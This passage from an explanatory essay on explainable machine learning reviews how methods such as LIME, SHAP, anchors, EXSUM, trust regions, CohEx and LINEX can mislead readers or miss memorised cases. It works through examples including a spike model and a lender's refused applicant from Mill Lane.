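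In one case, a combination of these methods reduced the model's reliance on the square, but the explanations shifted towards the clothes more than the model's behaviour did. The explanations also became less faithful. A developer who judged the model by its explanations would have overestimated the improvement. Dembinsky and colleagues could detect this only because they had built the shortcut themselves and could test the model on it separately.

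### What a reader needs besides the explanation

The cues in these experiments should be easier to find than most memorised quirks of the training data. A hospital tag or a message header affects many predictions in the same way, so it appears in many explanations, while a memorised label may affect only a few predictions.

If an accident affects a share p of inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen explanations include at least one affected input is

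1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the spike model, where p is about 8%, a 95% chance of including an explanation from the distorted region takes 36 explanations. For a rule that affects one applicant in a hundred, it takes 299. The LIME paper's method for selecting explanations may not help, because it gives more weight to features that matter in many explanations. For text, it weights a feature by the square root of its total score. If two words score the same in each explanation where they appear, a word in 100 explanations counts ten times as much as a word in one, so the method will tend to miss rare accidents.

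Even when an explanation includes the affected input, the reader also has to recognise the noise. Common sense is enough if the input is a passenger number. If the model has fitted noise through income, the reader needs outcomes for held-out cases to find out whether its use of income helps. A refused applicant usually has one explanation and no outcomes for anyone else, so she could object to a refusal based on Mill Lane but could not tell if the model had memorised an income.

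## Do people read too much into one explanation, and can its reach be stated?

People who have a single explanation often guess at the rest of the model's behaviour. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measured how unreliable such guesses can be. It used RoBERTa, a language model trained further to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One reviewer called a script memorable despite a shaky plot. The model correctly labelled the sentence positive, and SHAP gave "memorable" the highest score, 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word "for" scored −0.02.

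A reader might conclude that the model gives high scores to strongly positive words and ignores filler words. Zhou and colleagues tested the first half of that conclusion by stating it as a rule: any word at least as positive as "memorable" has a SHAP score of at least 0.48. The dataset rates each word's sentiment, so they could check the rule across the whole collection. They judge such rules by three numbers.

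- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the range the rule predicts.
- Sharpness is one minus the chance that the score of a randomly chosen word falls in that range. A wide range is easy to hit, so it has low sharpness.

The rule about "memorable" covers 1.6% of words and has a validity of 3.1%, so it is almost always wrong. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raises validity to 90.4%, but sharpness drops from 99.8% to 28.6%. A random word's score would fall in the wider range about 71% of the time, so the rule does little to distinguish positive words from others. The guess about filler words does better but is still unreliable, since only 64% of them score between −0.05 and 0.05.

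### Rules from 1, 10 and 30 explanations

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether reading more explanations helps, using simple formulas in place of human readers. One formula predicts that future scores for a type of word will fall between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores seen so far. Another makes a separate rule for every word it has seen. The table gives averages over five random selections of explanations. Each cell shows the rule's validity, followed by the share of random words whose scores would fall in the same range.

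| Explanations read | Positive words | Filler words | One rule per word seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% (random: 44%) | 73% (67%) | 41% (32%) |
| 10 | 75% (68%) | 84% (75%) | 68% (52%) |
| 30 | 82% (74%) | 86% (76%) | 78% (61%) |

The rule for positive words is no better than chance after one explanation and eight points better after 30. The word-by-word rules do best relative to chance, but after 30 explanations there are more than 500 of these rules and they still cover only 51% of words. They are right about every word in the explanations they came from, but only 78% of words in new sentences. The reader's rules have overfitted, which can happen even if the model and the explainer have not.

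A third formula starts from an assumption, such as that filler words should score near zero, and adjusts it to fit the explanations. Its validity for filler words barely changed with more explanations, going from 58% after one to 57% after 30.

Zhou and colleagues got a better result through careful work, spending about three hours writing nine rules from 300 sentences with the help of software. On new sentences, the rules covered every word and had a validity of 89.4%, against about 74% for random words. They call this understanding crude and say it misses many subtleties.

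The model classified 95.6% of test sentences correctly, and the study provides no evidence that it was overfitted. The study therefore shows how easily people could overgeneralise from explanations of a good model. An overfitted model might well make the problem worse, but the experiment did not test that.

### What people predict after seeing an explanation

*EXSUM* tests rules that readers might form. Researchers can find out what people actually do by showing them an explanation and asking them to predict the model's output for new inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) did this in *Anchors* with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course.

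The students predicted whether one model would classify a person as a high earner and whether another would predict that a released prisoner would be arrested again. For these tasks, they looked through ten of the model's predictions and predicted its output for ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing two. They also predicted how a third model would answer questions about two images. Each student saw LIME explanations for some tasks and anchors, which are if-then rules, for others. The researchers asked them to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

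The table shows how often the students gave an answer and, in brackets, how often those answers were right.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80% (55% right) | 89% (68%) | 43% (100%) |
| Re-arrest | 64% (83%) | 55% (98%) | 25% (98%) |
| Image 1 | 40% (62%) | 72% (58%) | 32% (93%) |
| Image 2 | 31% (68%) | 54% (76%) | 27% (99%) |

The clearest sign that people read too much into one explanation comes from the first image. After seeing one LIME explanation, students answered almost twice as many questions as before, but a smaller share of their answers were right. Multiplying the published averages gives a rough count of confident mistakes per 100 questions: 15 without an explanation, 30 with LIME and 2 with an anchor. On the income task, the counts were 36, 28 and 0.

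These mistakes are the study's closest measure of how often people applied an explanation where it did not hold. However, the study did not record the reason for each answer, and students also made mistakes without explanations. The groups were small, and some results changed direction after a second explanation. Accuracy with LIME fell from 98% to 73% on the re-arrest task but rose from 68% to 90% on the income task, where accuracy with anchors fell from 100% to 87%.

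The students who saw LIME explanations also gave more correct answers in total on all four tasks. On the income task, they got about 61 of every 100 cases right, compared with 43 for students who saw anchors. Anchors prevented mistakes mainly by leading people to say "I don't know" more often, which helps when a confident mistake would do serious harm but not when any answer better than a guess is useful.

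Other studies of readers point in a similar direction. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people to judge, for each of four types of explanation, one statement that followed from the explanation and one about something it left open. For example, a counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what to change but not which features matter most to the model. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree, which are simple enough to explain exactly, so unfaithful explanations cannot account for readers' errors.

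Participants understood lists of feature importance and pictures of the decision boundary best, but they also read more into them than into the other two types of explanation. Those who misread an explanation tended to be overconfident, while those who recognised its limits were less confident. Xuan and colleagues also cite work by Chromik and others in which people inferred how a model behaves globally from local feature scores.

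The review *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) lists several biases that could produce such errors. People tend to ignore how small a sample is, form an opinion from the first thing they see, and treat examples that come easily to mind as typical. The review also cites evidence that people are especially likely to ask for an explanation when an output seems abnormal, which supports the earlier suspicion that requests fall disproportionately on atypical inputs.

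The evidence from prediction tasks is still thin. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment with 1,250 lay participants, some of whom could see a linear model's weights. It argues that the results do not carry over to complex models, because predicting a linear model's output takes only simple multiplication. Zhou and colleagues report that earlier tests of whether explanations help people with a task were mostly negative, and suspect that poor understanding of the explanations is a major reason. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped language models predict other language models, but that does not show how well people would predict them. None of these studies compared readers given explanations of an overfitted model with readers given explanations of one that had not overfitted.

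### Anchors: a rule with its limits attached

An explanation that states where it applies should reduce these errors. The usual example for anchors is a film review containing "not bad". LIME gives "not" a positive score there, and a reader might expect the same in "not good", where the word has the opposite effect. The anchor is the rule that the model almost always labels a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad". A reader who sees "not good" knows that the rule does not apply.

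An anchor's precision is how often the model gives the same label when the rule applies, and its coverage is how often the rule applies. The method measures both on altered copies of the input. For text, it keeps the words in the rule and replaces others with similar words. For a table, it keeps the values in the rule and takes the rest of the row from other records.

The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. It runs the model on altered copies of the input until it can identify the few candidate rules with the highest precision, and keeps those. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those it has found that very probably reach a chosen precision (0.95 in the paper).

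The lender from earlier sections shows how the two numbers work together. Suppose that its 100 applicants include the 43-year-old from Mill Lane, and that the two applicants it approved despite high debts were the only long-standing customers in that group. For simplicity, we count real applicants instead of altered copies.

| Rule for "refused" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Debts above half of income | 18/20 = 0.90 | 20% |
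| Debts above half of income, and not a long-standing customer | 18/18 = 1 | 18% |
| Lives in Mill Lane | 1/10 = 0.10 | 10% |
| Lives in Mill Lane and is 43 | 1/1 = 1 | 1% |

With a required precision of 0.95, the first and third rules fail. An applicant with high debts gets the second rule, and the 43-year-old gets the fourth. Both rules have perfect precision, but the second describes a policy, while the fourth describes a memorised accident that affects a single person. Only the coverage shows this difference, so a lender that published only the precision would hide it.

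A rule can be narrow because the case lies close to the model's decision boundary, not because the model has memorised it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom an income model put just above the threshold, with a probability of 0.57. Almost any change to his details would have altered the prediction, so his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and education. The rule shows little beyond his closeness to the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases, although people may still apply it too widely.

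Anchors often had low coverage in tests on tabular data. The average anchor covered 28.6% of cases for one loan model and 1.1% for a neural network that predicted re-arrest. A well-chosen set of anchors covers many more cases than a random set. For another re-arrest model, the average anchor covered 4.8% of cases, but ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible together covered about half.

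Anchors have other drawbacks. The Alan Turing Institute notes that they require continuous features to be cut into ranges, which can lose information and create arbitrary thresholds. It also notes that checking precision takes many runs of the model, and that the search may find no suitable rule if the model is very complex. The precision also depends on how the method makes its altered copies, and a rule that works on artificial records may do worse on real ones. Günther and colleagues prove that imperfect anchors on decision trees are formally uninformative, but even an anchor that is uninformative in this sense can help people predict decisions.

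### How large is the region?

A list of feature scores could come with a similar statement of its limits. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest box around an input in which an explanation keeps a required level of fidelity. Their method runs the model at many points inside a box, then tries a larger box if the explanation meets that level at every point and a smaller one if it fails at any.

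For the spike model with one memorised label, we can work out the boxes exactly. Suppose the explanation must stay within 0.1 of the model's output. The box for the line at x = 0.2 then extends 0.28 on either side, up to the edge of the spike, and covers about 48% of all inputs. The box for the line at x = 0.51 extends only 0.009 on either side and covers about 1.8%.

In practice, the method can only test a sample of points, so it can miss a small region where the explanation fails. A box that extends 0.4 on either side of x = 0.2 includes the whole spike, and the line fails on about 5% of the box. About 62 random points give a 95% chance of detecting this failure. With ten features, a memorised label that affects 5% of the box's width along each feature takes up 0.05¹⁰ of its volume, or about one part in ten trillion. It would take about 30 trillion random points to have the same chance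 of detecting that.

The researchers also propose a strategy that concentrates on areas where the explanation's fidelity is already low. This should help when fidelity declines gradually, but the areas around a narrow spike show little sign of it. A certified box is therefore good evidence that the explanation holds for most of the region, but much weaker evidence that it contains no memorised cases.

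### One explanation for a group

Another option is to explain a group of similar inputs together. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, illustrate this with a model that predicts a disease from a patient's age and family history. They treat a feature as more important if a smaller change to it would alter the prediction. Age matters more on average, but the average hides three patterns. Both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives. Only age matters for middle-aged patients and for young ones with few affected relatives. Neither matters much for older patients, whose predictions are hard to change.

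The method, CohEx, divides the inputs into groups and gives each group the average of its members' explanations. It chooses the groups to keep the members' explanations close to that average, by minimising

(1/n)·Σ ‖explanation of x − average for the group containing x‖²

over all n inputs, with a penalty for using too many groups. After each regrouping, it recalculates the explanations using only data from within each group, so that the model's behaviour elsewhere has less influence on them.

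Averaging can hide a memorised case. Suppose a group contains 50 inputs to the spike model, 49 with a slope of 2 and one with a slope of −34.4. The average slope is about 1.3, which looks like a slightly weaker version of the trend. However, the average squared distance from the mean slope is about 26, and without the odd input it would be zero. A developer who published this spread with the average would warn readers that the explanation does not fit every input in the group.

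Meng and colleagues report two main drawbacks of CohEx. It takes a lot of computing time on complex tasks such as image recognition, and its groups can change from one run to the next. On bicycle rental data, the agreement between groupings from different runs was 44%, where 100% would mean identical groups. REPID, a rival tree-based method, scored 100%, but the members of its groups had less similar explanations. A person whose group changes between runs could receive two different explanations of the same decision.

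### LINEX: keeping only what is stable

*Locally Invariant Explanations* (Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) introduced LINEX, a method that aims to produce explanations that also hold for nearby inputs. It draws two samples of altered copies of the input and fits a linear surrogate in which every weight has two parts, one for each sample. The method adjusts the parts in turn, each to improve the surrogate's fit to its own sample, and limits their size so that neither sample dominates.

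If the two samples support opposite signs for a feature, their parts of its score reach opposite limits and cancel, so the feature gets a score of zero. If they support the same sign, the feature gets the weaker of the two scores. The proof assumes that the features of the altered copies are independent and that the method's other limit, on the total size of the weights, is loose enough. In one example, a feature's weight was −0.033 when fitted to a narrow sample, 0.084 when fitted to a wide one, and 0.029 when fitted to the combined data. LINEX gave it a weight of zero.

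The table compares an explanation's error at its own input with its error at neighbouring inputs from the test data. For the two image datasets, the LIME column shows a variant that uses more realistic altered copies, and LINEX used the same copies.

| Dataset | LIME, own → neighbouring | LINEX, own → neighbouring | SHAP, own → neighbouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.015 → 0.132 | 0.013 → 0.052 | 0.007 → 0.197 |
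| Medical visits | 0.158 → 0.214 | 0.130 → 0.164 | 0.000 → 0.091 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.001 → 0.277 | 0.100 → 0.304 | 0.000 → 1.962 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.100 → 0.412 | 0.090 → 0.279 | 0.003 → 1.376 |

SHAP's error is close to zero by design at the input it explains. On images, its explanations were almost useless for neighbouring inputs, although they transferred best on the medical data. LINEX transferred better than LIME on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Fashion-MNIST, it was slightly worse for neighbours and much worse at the explained input.

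LINEX's handling of opposite signs can give an awkward result when a model has memorised a label. Around x = 0.51 in the spike model, the best line has a slope of −27.8 over a narrow window and 1.97 over a wide one. If one sample came from each window, LINEX's rule would give x a score of zero, although x is the model's only feature. If the samples came from two wide windows, with slopes of 1.8 and 1.97, the score would be 1.8, which describes the trend and leaves out the memorised label. If both samples came from the same narrow window, which is closer to how LINEX normally works, both would probably give a steep negative slope, and the explanation would describe the spike.

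Stability therefore has a drawback when an explanation is supposed to expose a fault. Bove and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which more local explanations tend to be less stable, and note that users who don't know this may mistake instability for a defect. LINEX can also miss features that matter near a boundary between classes. In six Fashion-MNIST examples chosen to show this, blanking out the pixels that the LIME variant rated highest changed the predicted class, while blanking out LINEX's top pixels did not. LINEX also takes about 2.5 times as long as LIME.

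The researchers tried LINEX on a financial institution's fraud model, and experts found that its scores made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. This is encouraging for usability but weak evidence of faithfulness, because a correct explanation of a model that has learned noise should sometimes look wrong to an expert.

### Average fidelity and reliability where the explanation applies

An explanation with a good average fidelity score can still be unreliable in the cases most similar to the one it explains. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) measure average fidelity and reliability in similar cases separately. They describe each input x by features with values of +1 or −1, and explain the model's output f(x) with a list of weights w, at most k of which are non-zero. The weights must reproduce the output exactly at the explained input, so that w·x = f(x).

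The fidelity error is the average error of the explanation over all the altered copies z in the neighbourhood:

E[¼·(w·z − f(z))²].

The relevance error covers only the inputs for which the explanation gives the same value as it does for x:

E[¼·(f(z) − f(x))² | w·z = w·x].

In the loan example, an approved applicant's income and debt ratio explain the decision. If 2% of the applicants who match on both would be refused, the relevance error is 0.02. Relevance error resembles one minus an anchor's precision, but it also works for numerical outputs. A second example explains an 8% interest rate as 11 points for a short credit history minus 3 for low debts, a calculation that an if-then rule could not express.

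The two errors can differ greatly. Suppose an explanation uses five binary features with equal weights, and the neighbourhood contains every combination of values equally often. Only one input in 32 matches x on all five features. If the explanation is wrong on all of those matching inputs and right on all the others, its fidelity error is about 3% and its relevance error is nearly 100%.

Koriche and colleagues prove that it cannot get worse than this. In their neighbourhoods, a setting σ controls how closely the altered copies cluster around x, and

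relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error.

A copy keeps all k features with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k, and any copy that does so has w·z = w·x. For inputs with that value, the explanation predicts f(x), so its error is exactly what the relevance error measures. These inputs therefore contribute at least 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k times the relevance error to the average error.

The next table shows the factor for an explanation with five features. Its last column gives the share of altered copies that are identical to the original when the input has 20 features.

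| σ | Chance that a feature changes | Relevance error is at most | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 × fidelity error | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 × fidelity error | 0.2% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 × fidelity error | 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3 × fidelity error | 38% |

The guarantee is tight only when the neighbourhood is narrow. At σ = 3, more than a third of the neighbours are the original input itself, for which the explanation is correct by design, so a low error there is little evidence that the explanation holds for other inputs.

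Computation is another limitation. Minimising the relevance error directly is intractable for neural networks, so the researchers minimise the fidelity error on a sample instead. On the largest test problems, their exact method could no longer certify that its answer was the best. Their faster approximate method needs many more samples as σ grows. Both methods had consistently lower relevance errors than LIME in their experiments, although LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error. Choosing an explainer by average fidelity could therefore mean choosing the less reliable one for the inputs it appears to describe.

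For the 43-year-old from Mill Lane, an explanation based on age and street could have a relevance error of zero. The method would check it on artificial applicants who share her age and street but differ in other ways, even though none of the lender's other real applicants share both. She would need to know how many real applicants match, as well as the error, to see that the explanation applies only to her.
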